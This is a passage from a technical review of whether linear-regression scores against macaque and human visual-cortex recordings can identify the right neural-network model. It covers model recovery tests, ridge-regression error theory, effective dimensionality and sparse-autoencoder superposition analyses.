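The adversarially trained network's images emphasised whole face contours, while the standard network's images emphasised textures such as hair and fur.

Ten sites and two networks are a small sample, but a larger experiment had similar results. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) describes ridge regressions from ten networks to recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT in five macaques. All the networks except AlexNet, an early image network, predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well, yet the images they produced differed substantially. Images from adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for some recording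 channels.

The group also made images for which the two ResNets' predictions differed as much as possible. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that these images excited the neurons when the adversarially trained network predicted excitation and the standard one predicted suppression, and suppressed them when the predictions were reversed. Wang infers that both networks contain the features needed to predict responses to photographs, but that the predictive features found only in the standard network are more often spurious.

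In human fMRI, models with similar scores also rely on different image details. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted ridge regressions from 14 standard networks to areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or scenes. Changes to an image too small for people to see could move a model's predicted response from one extreme to the other. A change that worked on one standard network had little effect on the others, and the directions to which any two were most sensitive were almost at right angles. Most of these models therefore can't match the brain's most sensitive direction, whatever their scores. Adversarially trained networks agreed with each other more, and the changes that shifted their predictions were recognisable, such as making an image more face-like. McNeal and Ratan Murty haven't yet shown the altered images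 to people in a scanner, so the claim that such networks are closer to the brain is still a prediction.

### Is the network at fault, or the regression?

Prince and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network's features more like those of IT. The regression theory allows a second explanation, that 800 photographs were too few to determine the weights on the standard network's features. More photographs would correct the weights, but they wouldn't help if the features themselves were wrong. The published comparisons mainly varied the network, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. Prince and colleagues say they plan to vary the mapping too.

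Some evidence suggests that the mapping matters. According to *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, sparse mappings made encoding models more resistant to small image changes, by up to 51 per cent at the median, without reducing accuracy. Adversarial training also increased resistance, but it lowered accuracy on brain data. If this trade-off holds generally, ranking networks by linear score alone would count against the networks that control neurons best, although resistance to small image changes isn't the same as control of a living neuron.

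*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) takes both precautions. To alter the activity of groups of IT neurons, it uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a mapping with penalties on both the squares and the absolute values of the weights. It fits the mapping on 10,000 to 11,000 images, more than 12 times as many as Prince and colleagues used. Fitting a mapping from a standard network on that many images would be a useful comparison, because the gap in control should narrow if the regression was the main problem.

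### What successful control adds to a score

Researchers have also had success with standard networks. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used a model based on AlexNet to make images that drove chosen macaque neurons harder than hundreds of natural images did. They also tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours' activity low, and MIT News reports that for most neurons tested, the target's activity rose with little increase in its neighbours. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle (2025) fitted a linear regression from the standard network Inception V3 to human fMRI responses. Images made using this fit reliably drove the targeted visual areas.

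These results are consistent with the later failures because the tests differ in difficulty. To excite a neuron strongly, an image only has to change enough in roughly the right direction. Driving the neuron through 11 response levels in order, starting from a given photograph, requires the model's prediction to hold at every level. Keeping its neighbours quiet also requires the model to capture how the neurons differ. An fMRI area is an easier target than a single neuron because many features that excite one of its neurons will also excite others.

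Some methods keep the images close to natural ones, which avoids the directions where the weights are least reliable. A talk in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* session describes an image generator trained on ordinary pictures and steered by an fMRI encoding model. In 12 new participants, its images produced more selective responses in the targeted areas than natural images did. The images also depended on what the generator had learned about ordinary pictures, so the success can't be credited to the fitted weights alone.

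Choosing existing images is an even less demanding test. *Functionally distinct sub-regions of the parahippocampal place area* used encoding models to select pairs of images that would separate two parts of a scene-selective area, and a preregistered experiment with 15 people confirmed the difference. This is a valuable test of a prediction, but the models only had to predict responses to existing images, so weights like (1, 10) could have passed.

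Graded control without an image generator is therefore the strongest of these tests. It checks how the response changes along directions in which natural images barely vary, which an ordinary linear score leaves almost untested. But success wouldn't make the individual weights meaningful. Rotating a layer's features and refitting the ridge regression changes the weights but not the predictions, so the synthesis program could produce the same images, and control the neuron equally well, with different weights.

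## Can a linear score pick out the right model when the answer is known?

When researchers score networks on a real brain, nobody knows which network should score highest. To test the score itself, they can replace the brain with a system they understand. In a model recovery test, they generate data from one candidate model, score every candidate on those data as they would on experimental data, and check whether the generating model scores highest. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* treats this check as essential before anyone trusts a model comparison, and makes the test deliberately hard by simulating from models whose outputs correlate at about 0.94.

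In 2017, Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience's methods on a simulated microprocessor. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that artificial networks are a better test bed, because their units combine inputs much as neurons do and trained networks predict real recordings.

### Fifteen networks with nearly the same score

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, first used Brain-Score to compare 15 image networks with real recordings from macaque visual cortex. Eleven were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, and four were vision transformers, which use an operation called attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. Despite these differences, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT.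 The exception was V1, where the top three networks were all VOneNets, whose designers had built in known properties of V1.

Such a narrow spread could mean that the networks are about equally good or equally bad models of these areas, or that the score can't tell them apart. Researchers have drawn conclusions about the brain's wiring from such comparisons. In 2019 Kar and colleagues argued for recurrent connections in the ventral stream, partly because recurrent networks, which feed activity back into earlier steps, predicted neurons better. In 2021 Nonaka and colleagues introduced their own similarity measure, found that purely feedforward networks scored best on it, and concluded that feedforward connections matter.

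### Six architectures in place of a brain

To find out what the score can detect, Han and colleagues replaced the macaque with a network. They used six architectures: the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, the recurrent network CORnet-S, the transformer ViT-B/32, and MLP-Mixer-B/16, which alternately mixes information across patches of the image and across features. One network served as the target and all six architectures competed to predict it. The correct candidate had the same architecture and training images as the target but had started from different random weights. (MLP-Mixer was an exception. Its candidate had the same weights as the target, so its success proves little.)

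The procedure closely followed ordinary practice. The researchers used 3,200 images of synthetic objects from Brain-Score's stimulus set. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, far more than the few hundred sites in a typical recording study. They reduced each candidate layer to about 6,900 random projections, fitted a ridge regression to every target unit, and took the median correlation on held-out images. Each candidate's score for a target layer was that of its best layer. The target's responses contained no noise.

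For most target layers, the correct architecture had the highest median score. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, another architecture scored higher. CORnet-S scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, so a researcher who trusted the score would have inferred recurrent connections in a network that has none. For other layers, the correct architecture scored highest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, even with noiseless data.

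The paper also reports that AlexNet predicts the brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet, or slightly better, and that other networks show the same pattern. Few people would conclude that a macaque's visual cortex is as similar to AlexNet as a second AlexNet is. Han and colleagues infer that linear scores may be close to the limit of what they can reveal about architecture. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, however, because some targets are easier to predict than others. For instance, a recording site that picks up several neurons may respond more smoothly than a single unit in a network. Still, the comparison shows that a correlation well below 1 is not evidence that a network has the wrong architecture.

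### The identifiability index

To summarise how well a score singles out the correct architecture, Han and colleagues define an identifiability index:

(score of the correct candidate − mean score of the others) / (score of the correct candidate + mean score of the others)

If the correct candidate scores 0.80 and the others average 0.60, the index is 0.20/1.40, or 0.14. An index of zero means that the correct candidate scores the same as the average of the wrong ones. Because the index uses an average, it can be positive even when recovery fails. Suppose the correct candidate scores 0.80, one wrong candidate scores 0.82 and the other four each score 0.50. The index is then 0.17, higher than in the first example, even though a wrong candidate has the highest score.

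The researchers used the index to compare four sets of images: the synthetic objects, 3,000 photographs from ImageNet (the networks' training set), 3,000 pictures collected from the web, and 135 images of texture and noise. The index was lowest for texture and noise with every target network, even in early layers, although Brain-Score uses such images to compare models of V1 and V2. It was at least as high for the web pictures as for the ImageNet photographs, so the stimuli don't have to match the training images exactly. The index also rose with depth in the target network.

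Han and colleagues conclude that more natural images make identification easier. However, the texture set was also more than 20 times smaller than the others, and a regression fitted to about 100 images estimates its weights much less accurately than one fitted to 2,500. Repeating the test with an equally small sample of photographs would show how much of the difference comes from image content.

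They also recommend recording more neurons. When they included every unit of the target layers, the correct architecture scored clearly higher than the others, but they tested this only with CKA, which compares whole populations. A linear score is the median of separate regressions, one per unit. Adding units makes the median more precise but doesn't help any single regression distinguish the candidates, and with 3,000 units the median is already quite precise. More neurons would help a real study with 100 sites but probably wouldn't have corrected the errors with ResNet18.

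### Convolution or attention?

No model will match the brain in every detail, so researchers often ask a broader question, such as whether visual cortex works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues tested whether linear scores can answer it by using networks of known architecture as targets in place of the brain. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with each target, leaving out the target's own architecture. The scores of the two classes didn't differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of ViT-L/16. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks from the two classes usually overlapped. Comparing one network of each kind could therefore support either conclusion, depending on which two were used.

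### Twenty models and simulated human choices

These results are hard to apply to an experiment because they were obtained without noise. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a larger recovery test with realistic noise, but they simulated human choices, not neural responses. They chose behaviour because its variability is much easier to simulate than that of neurons, which share noise in complicated ways.

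Their starting point was a public dataset in which people saw three photographs at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854 objects, and picked the odd one out. To predict a choice, a model first multiplies its features for each image by a fitted matrix W. The similarity S between two images is the inner product of their transformed features. The odd one out should be the image that doesn't belong to the most similar pair, so for the images a, b and c

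P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. If S_bc is 2, S_ab is 1, S_ac is 0 and T is 1, the model picks a with a probability of 0.67.

Avitan and Golan took the last representational layer of 20 vision models and, for each model, fitted a matrix W to about 4.5 million human choices. They then set each model's temperature so that its simulated choices varied as much as people's do (one person's choice matches the majority of the others 67.8 per cent of the time). In each simulation, one of these fitted models produced answers to new triplets of images. The researchers then returned to the original features of all 20 models, including the one that had produced the answers, fitted a new W for each to part of the synthetic data, and used it to predict choices about images left out of the fitting.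 They ran 600 simulations at each dataset size, with 30 random samples for each of the 20 models.

With a few thousand training triplets, the linear score picked out the right model less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. With 100,000 triplets, which is typical of smaller experiments, it did so less than 50 per cent of the time. The rate levelled off below 80 per cent, even with 4.2 million triplets.

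Identifying the true model's general type wasn't much easier than identifying the model itself. The researchers added ten more models, most of them trained to match images with text, and checked whether the highest-scoring model had the same kind of training objective as the true model. It did in 73.7 per cent of simulations. It had the same architecture type in 70.3 per cent, although there were only two types, convolutional and transformer.

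### Why the true model can lose

A model that generated the data should have an advantage in predicting them, since some matrix W reproduces its choices exactly, apart from the noise. But that matrix has to be estimated from limited, noisy data. The resulting errors were systematic. Four of the 20 models ranked worse than second on average at predicting data they had generated themselves, and a ResNet-50 version of CLIP repeatedly ranked first on data from other models.

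One possible explanation is that models with more features can imitate the others because they have more weights to fit. Avitan and Golan tested this by reducing every model to 500 principal components, so that all had the same number of weights, but recovery didn't improve.

They then looked for properties that predicted how far the true model would beat each rival. One was how much fitting W to human choices changed a model's geometry, meaning the distances between its representations of the images. They measured this shift as 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after fitting. It was 0.17 for the CLIP model and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-V2, one of the models that often lost on its own data. True models with large shifts tended to win by less or to lose, and rivals with large shifts tended to do worse on other models' data.

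The penalty on W is a likely reason. It pulls W towards a matrix that only rescales the original features and leaves their geometry intact. This makes it harder to recover the large change that made Inception-ResNet-V2's choices humanlike. CLIP needs only a small change because its original features are already close to human judgements. If every simulated dataset resembles human choices, a model whose features start out this close can beat the model that generated the data.

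The other property was the effective dimensionality of the true model's fitted features, roughly the number of directions that carry much of their variance. Models with more such directions were harder to recover. This result is less certain than the one for the shift, because it was no longer significant when the researchers used a different estimate of dimensionality. Both results are correlations across only 20 models, so they don't prove what causes the errors.

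### Accuracy against identifiability

Restricting W makes the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. The table gives their accuracy on the real human choices, calculated from the figures Avitan and Golan report for their 20 models. Chance accuracy is 33.3 per cent.

| Matrix W | Fitted weights for 1,024 features | Average accuracy, per cent | Lowest and highest model |
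|---|---|---|---|
| None (original features) | 0 | 43.2 | 36.9–53.7 |
| Diagonal (one weight per feature) | 1,024 | 49.4 | 39.9–55.8 |
| 30 columns | 30,720 | 55.7 | 51.2–59.4 |
| Full | 1,048,576 | 55.5 | 50.7–59.6 |

Fitting a full matrix raises the average by about 12 points and nearly halves the range between the best and worst models. It can also remove a clear difference between two models. On the original features, a large vision transformer scored 53.7 per cent and the CLIP model 47.8 per cent. With a full matrix, the vision transformer scored 59.3 per cent and CLIP 59.6 per cent, which wasn't a significant difference.

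When Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery test with different restrictions on W, they found a clear trade-off in which more flexible matrices gave higher accuracy but poorer recovery. But the table suggests that not all of this flexibility is useful, since a matrix with 30 columns predicts people's responses as well as a full one with 34 times as many weights. Researchers who choose a mapping by accuracy alone would have little reason to prefer the smaller matrix, but a recovery test could give them one.

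### Does this apply to neurons?

Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how severe the trade-off is for neural data. A recording provides hundreds of graded responses to each image, compared with a triplet's single choice out of three, and that extra information might make the right model easier to find.

However, both kinds of data share the underlying problem. A mapping from 1,024 features to the 168 IT sites in Brain-Score is also a matrix. Like W, it can rescale and mix the features, which can make different networks more alike. The ridge penalty can also favor a network whose largest components already match the neurons.

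Noise makes the remaining differences harder to detect. With a noise ceiling of 0.50, the gap between two networks' correlations shrinks by half. Dividing by the ceiling restores the gap but also doubles the sampling error.

A recovery test for brain scores could combine the two designs. Researchers would fit each network to real recordings, use the fitted models to generate responses, add noise that matches the recordings, and then score all the networks on these responses from scratch. This would be harder in one respect than the test by Han and colleagues, which used unmodified network units as targets and so kept the differences between networks. Models fitted to the same brain would all produce similar responses, as the leading candidates in a real comparison do.

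Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) ran a recovery test on simulated neural activity in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, though without a linear score. Their target was a simulated zebrafish larva with a 36-unit circuit that responds to moving stripes. A language model guided an automated search for programs that predict the circuit's activity. For familiar kinds of motion, the best program predicted this activity better than established forecasting methods. But programs found this way failed on a combination of motions they hadn't been fitted on, and their internal connections didn't match the circuit's. When the researchers specified which units were connected, the search closely recovered the signs and strengths of the connections.

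In the zebrafish simulation, the correct model also did worse than a trivial one when it lacked the visual input. The circuit's own equations predicted its activity less accurately than a baseline that assumed constant activity, because the simulated circuit falls silent without input. Brain scores use the stimulus, but a similar failure could occur if neurons respond to something the experimenter didn't record, such as the animal's movements.

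### Is architecture the right thing to look for?

Both recovery studies also allow a more favourable reading, because the linear score found the right model far more often than guessing would. It was correct for most layers in one study and in nearly 80 per cent of simulations in the other. The score also detects large differences in real data. When Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks with fMRI responses to short videos, the 26 that had learned various tasks from indoor scenes consistently scored below all the others. They found ties among the top networks, with several average scores inside the leader's 95 per cent confidence interval for most brain regions.

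Comparisons between networks give similar results. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests whether networks from the same family predict each other better than networks from different families. With the linear score, the average for same-family pairs was about two standard deviations above the average for mixed pairs. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a random same-family pair would outscore a random mixed pair about 92 per cent of the time. Stricter measures separated the families better.

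Another reply is that we shouldn't expect a score based on representations to reveal architecture. Two architectures that learn the same task from the same images may develop similar features, and a high score between them is then correct. ResNet18 and CORnet-S are a plausible case, since a recurrent network run for several steps resembles a ResNet that uses the same weights in successive layers. Networks with the same architecture and task can also have very different representations. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed a vision transformer's weights by only 1.3 per cent in overall size, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. Yet its representations, as measured by CKA, became less similar to the original network's than an untrained transformer's were. A linear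 mapping might undo part of that change, but the result shows that architecture and task constrain a network's representations only loosely.

This reply is a good argument against using brain scores as evidence for recurrence or attention, and Han and colleagues themselves conclude that anatomical and other experiments will have to settle such questions. But the reply doesn't explain the errors in the behavioural study. The 20 models in that study had clearly different geometries before fitting, with correlations between their image distances typically from 0.2 to 0.5, and the fitted matrices made them alike.

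A defender of linear mappings could answer that these models do share the information that a weighted sum can extract. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) suggests that this information may be more consistent across model families than their geometry is. If so, a tie between two networks reflects information they have in common. But a researcher who accepts this answer can't treat small differences in linear score as evidence that one network is the better model.

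Tied scores can also hide differences between predictions. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) predicts people's fMRI responses from either a network or another person's brain, and checks which dimensions of the responses each source captures. Among pairs of sources whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.01, two brains captured similar dimensions, while pairs that included a network differed more in the dimensions they captured.

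### Choosing stimuli that separate the candidates

If candidate models make nearly the same predictions for ordinary photographs, adding more photographs will separate them only slowly. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing stimuli on which the models disagree. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) did this for six models of how people judge the similarity of faces. The models' geometries overlapped for randomly chosen faces, but for sets of faces optimised for disagreement, each layer's geometry was clearly distinct from that of every layer in the other models.

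If the score uses a fitted linear regression, a wrong prediction for such images could come from the regression rather than the network, because the images may change features whose weights ordinary photographs barely constrain. Refitting the regression on some of the new images would reduce this problem, but it would also allow the candidates' predictions to become more alike again.

Every candidate model may also predict poorly on unfamiliar stimuli. Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization*, used a trained game-playing network, an untrained one and the contents of the game's memory to predict the fMRI responses of people playing Super Mario Bros. All three did about equally well on the levels used for fitting, and none generalised to new levels. The drop in accuracy on new levels was generally larger than the differences between the models.

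Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli around a specific difference in mechanism. For example, distant parts of an image can't influence each other's effect on an early unit in a network with only local connections, but they can in a densely connected one. An experimenter could change two distant parts of an image separately and together, and check whether a neuron's response to both changes equals the sum of its responses to each.

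## What besides brain-like computation can raise a linear score?

Han and colleagues found that convolutional networks and vision transformers get almost the same linear scores on visual cortex, so a high score may have causes other than a shared way of computing. Canatar and colleagues used a theory from statistical physics to calculate how the prediction error of ridge regression depends on the network's features, the neural responses and the number of training stimuli, which helps identify those causes.

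### Strong and weak patterns

The feature table X has one row for each of P stimuli. Multiplying X by its transpose gives a P × P table, XXᵀ, which measures how similarly the network responds to each pair of stimuli. Each eigenvector of this table is a pattern that assigns a number to every stimulus. One pattern might be high for all pictures of faces and low for the rest. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the network's features vary along pattern *i*. Apart from a scaling factor, these are the same eigenvalues that determine a mapping's effective degrees of freedom.

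The neural responses also vary along these patterns. If Y is the table of responses and vᵢ is the *i*-th eigenvector, then Wᵢ = ‖Yᵀvᵢ‖²/‖Y‖² is the share of the neural variance that lies along pattern *i*. The shares add up to 1. After a fit to *p* randomly chosen stimuli, the expected error is

E(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p), where Eᵢ(p) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

Two further equations define κ and γ, which are the same for every pattern:

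κ = α + κ Σᵢ λᵢ/(pλᵢ + κ)

γ = Σᵢ pλᵢ²/(pλᵢ + κ)²

κ appears on both sides of its equation, so we have to solve for it numerically. κ acts as the effective penalty, and it can stay well above zero even when the ridge penalty α is zero.

Each term in the error is the product of Wᵢ, the neural variance along a pattern, and Eᵢ, the fraction of that variance that remains unexplained. Without training data, every Eᵢ is 1. As the data grow, Eᵢ falls towards zero for every pattern with a positive eigenvalue, fastest where the eigenvalue is large. Eᵢ depends on the network, the stimuli, the penalty and the amount of data, but not on the neurons.

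For example, suppose a regression with no penalty uses 600 of 1,000 stimuli for training. Of the 1,000 patterns, 100 are strong, with eigenvalues 100 times as large as those of the other 900. The formula gives an Eᵢ of about 0.0002 for each strong pattern and 0.53 for each weak one. With the same features, the error is therefore 0.0002 if all the neural variance lies along the strong patterns, 0.53 if it all lies along the weak ones, and 0.26 if it is evenly divided between the two groups.

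If all 1,000 eigenvalues are equal instead, every Eᵢ is 0.4, so the error is 0.4 whatever the neurons do. The network then treats no two stimuli as similar, and the regression can learn nothing from one stimulus about another. It reproduces the 600 training responses and fails on the other 400. (Canatar and colleagues define the error over all the stimuli, including those used for training.)

### Equal errors with different geometry

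Two networks can have the same total error and get different things wrong. To capture this, Canatar and colleagues write W̃ᵢ for the product WᵢEᵢ and define an error radius R and an error dimension D:

R = √(Σᵢ W̃ᵢ²)

D = (Σᵢ W̃ᵢ)² / Σᵢ W̃ᵢ²

The total error equals R√D, where the radius R measures the overall size of the error terms and the dimension D measures how many patterns share the error. The table compares two networks with four patterns each.

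| Error terms | Radius | Dimension | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 |

The first network fails along a single pattern and predicts everything else perfectly, while the second makes a small error along every pattern. A researcher trying to improve the first would look for one missing property, but that search would be pointless with the second.

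To test the theory, Canatar and colleagues fitted ridge regressions from 516 layers of 32 image networks to macaque recordings. The V1 and V2 recordings were responses to 135 texture images, and the V4 and IT recordings were responses to 3,200 pictures of objects. When they trained on 60 per cent of the stimuli, the errors calculated from the theory agreed closely with the measured errors, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.90 for V1 and V2. Agreement was worse when they trained on a larger share. The theory assumes that responses depend only on the stimulus, so it leaves out neural noise.

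Networks with similar errors had a range of radii and dimensions, though a narrower range than Canatar and colleagues had expected. Adversarially trained networks predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as standard ones, but fewer patterns accounted for their errors. Some learning curves also crossed. For example, one late layer of ResNet18 had the lowest error in IT when the training set was small and the highest when it was large.

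### What training changes

Training a network on object recognition lowered the error in every area, most clearly in V2, V4 and IT. In these three areas the radius shrank while the dimension grew, so the remaining error was smaller but spread over more patterns.

To find which factor was responsible in IT, Canatar and colleagues used the formula to calculate the error of hybrids that combined the eigenvalues of a trained ResNet-50 with the shares Wᵢ of an untrained one, and vice versa. Swapping the shares changed the error, but swapping the eigenvalues hardly did, even though the untrained network's eigenvalues fell off much faster. Training had improved the score by aligning the network's patterns with the neural responses, which is evidence that the score in IT reflects more than the shape of the network's spectrum.

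The same swap between early and late layers showed that late layers predict IT better because of their shares. Early layers predict V1 better because of their eigenvalues, and this holds with either set of shares. Calculating those eigenvalues requires no neural recordings, so the advantage of early layers in V1 is weak evidence that they compute what V1 computes.

### Do features with more dimensions predict better?

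If eigenvalues alone can lower the error, some networks may score well because their features vary in many different ways. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this variety with the effective dimensionality:

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Four equal eigenvalues give a value of 4. Eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 give only 1.2, because the first direction holds most of the variance. Unlike the effective degrees of freedom, this number doesn't depend on a ridge penalty.

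A network whose features vary along one dimension can predict a neuron only if that dimension is exactly the right one. A network with hundreds of dimensions is more likely to include some that the regression can use, so it should tend to score higher. In simulations, Elmoznino and Bonner showed that dimensionality can largely determine the score when it differs a lot between networks and all of them overlap somewhat with the brain. It has little influence when the networks differ mainly in how well their dimensions match the brain's.

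They then examined 568 convolutional layers, mostly from ResNets that were either trained on various tasks or untrained. They calculated each layer's effective dimensionality from its responses to 10,000 photographs and its linear score from the same IT recordings that Canatar and colleagues used. The two were strongly correlated. The correlation persisted when they compared only copies of the same layer trained on different tasks, where depth and number of units are the same. It also persisted among untrained networks, and when they replaced linear regression with RSA, which fits no weights. Human fMRI responses from an object-selective area gave a similar result. The correlation was weaker in most other areas and absent in macaque V1.

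The number of features predicts the linear score much less well. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports that having more than 1,000 features helped a little in V4 (a correlation of 0.46) and that the number of features made no significant difference in IT.

Canatar and colleagues found no strong relation between effective dimensionality and error in any area. They used more varied architectures than Elmoznino and Bonner, who warn against comparing dimensionality across architectures because details such as normalisation layers can change it without any learning. Elmoznino and Bonner also averaged each convolutional filter's output over all positions in the image before measuring dimensionality. When Canatar and colleagues did the same, they found a fairly strong correlation in IT despite the mixed architectures, so the averaging seems to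 matter more than the choice of networks. Averaging also made the predictions worse, so the relation is strongest when the features have lost useful information.

Under Elmoznino and Bonner's theory, high-dimensional networks should predict neurons better even if the brain's own representation has few dimensions, so a network could score high and still differ greatly from the brain. But they don't dismiss dimensionality as an artefact, because higher-dimensional networks were also better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 pictures each. To test whether visual cortex is also high-dimensional, they suggest showing animals stimuli that vary along as many of a network's dimensions as possible and checking whether the neural responses vary along as many.

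### Is the field rediscovering regression?

*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, a 2024 position paper by Schaeffer, Khona and four co-authors, argues that the field never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted predictive accuracy as a substitute and then overfitted to it. The paper describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. It says the highest-scoring networks are those that suit the built-in biases of linear regression, which could include a bias toward high-dimensional features. A sister version, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, is milder and calls the method overused.

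Their main example is the brain's navigation circuit, where they say the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the circuit. The circuit contains grid cells, which each fire at regularly spaced places that form a hexagonal lattice over the floor. Some researchers hold that such cells emerge when a network learns path integration, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) reports that trained networks almost always master this task but almost never develop grid-like units unless researchers insert them by other means. According to *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete), the inserted units also lack key properties of real grid cells. Others contest these findings, and Sorscher and Mel presented *When and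 why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* as a contradictory result.

If the critics are right about the circuit, the example shows that a model can rank first and still be wrong about something physiologists can see in single cells, but not that this is common. Physiologists know far more about the tuning of grid cells than about most of IT, so few other areas offer such a clear check.

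Huang and colleagues provide a purer example of optimizing for the score. They took the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, and changed its weights while keeping its outputs fixed. Using the neural recordings to guide the changes, they could lower its IT score to 0.618 or raise it to 0.719. That range of 0.101 is wider than the 0.075 range across all the networks they compared, and the higher-scoring version beat all of them. Neither the task nor the architecture changed, so the ranking can't be evidence for either, though the network's internal features may have become more like IT's.

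However, the field has found more than properties of regression. When Canatar and colleagues swapped eigenvalues and shares, the benefit of training came, in IT, from the shares, which depend on the neurons.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reject the dimensionality explanation on other grounds. They count models of memory and navigation among the method's successes, and note that the best-matching layers tend to follow the order of the brain areas. They argue that such a specific correspondence would not arise if dimensionality were all that mattered, but acknowledge that the ordering isn't universal and that untrained networks often predict neurons well above chance.

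Their argument is strongest for areas recorded with the same images. V4 and IT responses often come from one set of images, and each layer has a single effective dimensionality on that set. If higher dimensionality always raised the score, the same layer would predict both areas best. In the 2014 study by Yamins, Hong and colleagues, the top layer predicted IT best while the layer below it predicted V4 well, which a single ranking of layers by dimensionality can't explain.

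Comparisons of V1 with IT are less convincing, because experimenters often show different images for each. Canatar and colleagues found that, in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the eigenvalues fell more slowly in early layers for the V1 textures and in late layers for the IT objects. The choice of images alone could therefore favour early layers for V1 and late layers for IT.

Dimensionality could also produce an ordering if each area had its own best value. Elmoznino and Bonner fitted peaked curves to their data, and the peak came at a higher dimensionality in V2 than in V1, and in IT than in V4. Dimensionality also tends to rise with depth in their networks. Deeper layers could then match higher areas because they have roughly the right number of dimensions, even if the dimensions themselves were different. Elmoznino and Bonner offer this only as a possibility. Researchers could test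 it by comparing layers of equal dimensionality, or by swapping eigenvalues and shares between the layers that best match V4 and IT.

### When shared units lower the score

A linear score can also be too low. Many interpretability researchers think networks use superposition, representing more features than they have units by letting several features share a unit. This works when the features rarely occur together.

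Suppose a layer has two units and three features, a, b and c, of which at most one is present in any picture. Unit 1 is active for a or c, and unit 2 for b or c. A neuron responds only to c. Both units are active only when c is present, so the layer identifies c without error, but no weighted sum of the two units equals the neuron's response. If the three features and the empty picture are equally common, the best linear mapping explains two thirds of the neuron's variance. If the layer had a separate unit for c, the mapping would explain all of it.

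A common tool for separating such features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be nonzero for any one input. Ideally, each number stands for one feature. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) first tested this on toy networks that had to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks that started from different random weights arranged their shared features differently. Linear regression from one toy network to another generally improved when the predictors were the numbers in the autoencoder's list instead of the raw unit activations.

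They then predicted human fMRI responses to photographs in high-level visual areas. In the participant they report in detail, using autoencoder outputs in place of raw units raised the linear score by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and by 3.5 per cent for a vision transformer. The other three participants showed similar gains. The autoencoders were trained on the networks' activations, without any brain data. The difference between the two networks' gains suggests that a ranking based on raw units partly reflects how each network distributes its features across units.

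Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may construct new features instead of recovering ones that the network uses. The autoencoder contains a nonlinear step, which makes the full path from units to voxels nonlinear, even though only the last part is fitted to the brain. Its output is also longer than its input, which could help for the same reasons that high dimensionality does. An untrained autoencoder of the same size is a good control for both, and Longon and colleagues use one when they compare networks with each other. They also took ResNet-50's features from the centre of the image only, and the gain over the baseline might shrink if the regression received the whole layer.

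Autoencoders also introduce errors. When Longon and colleagues passed both networks' activations through autoencoders, linear regression from one network to the other usually did worse than it did with raw units. They attribute this partly to the autoencoders' imperfect reconstructions, whose errors add up.

### Sentence length and neighbouring scans

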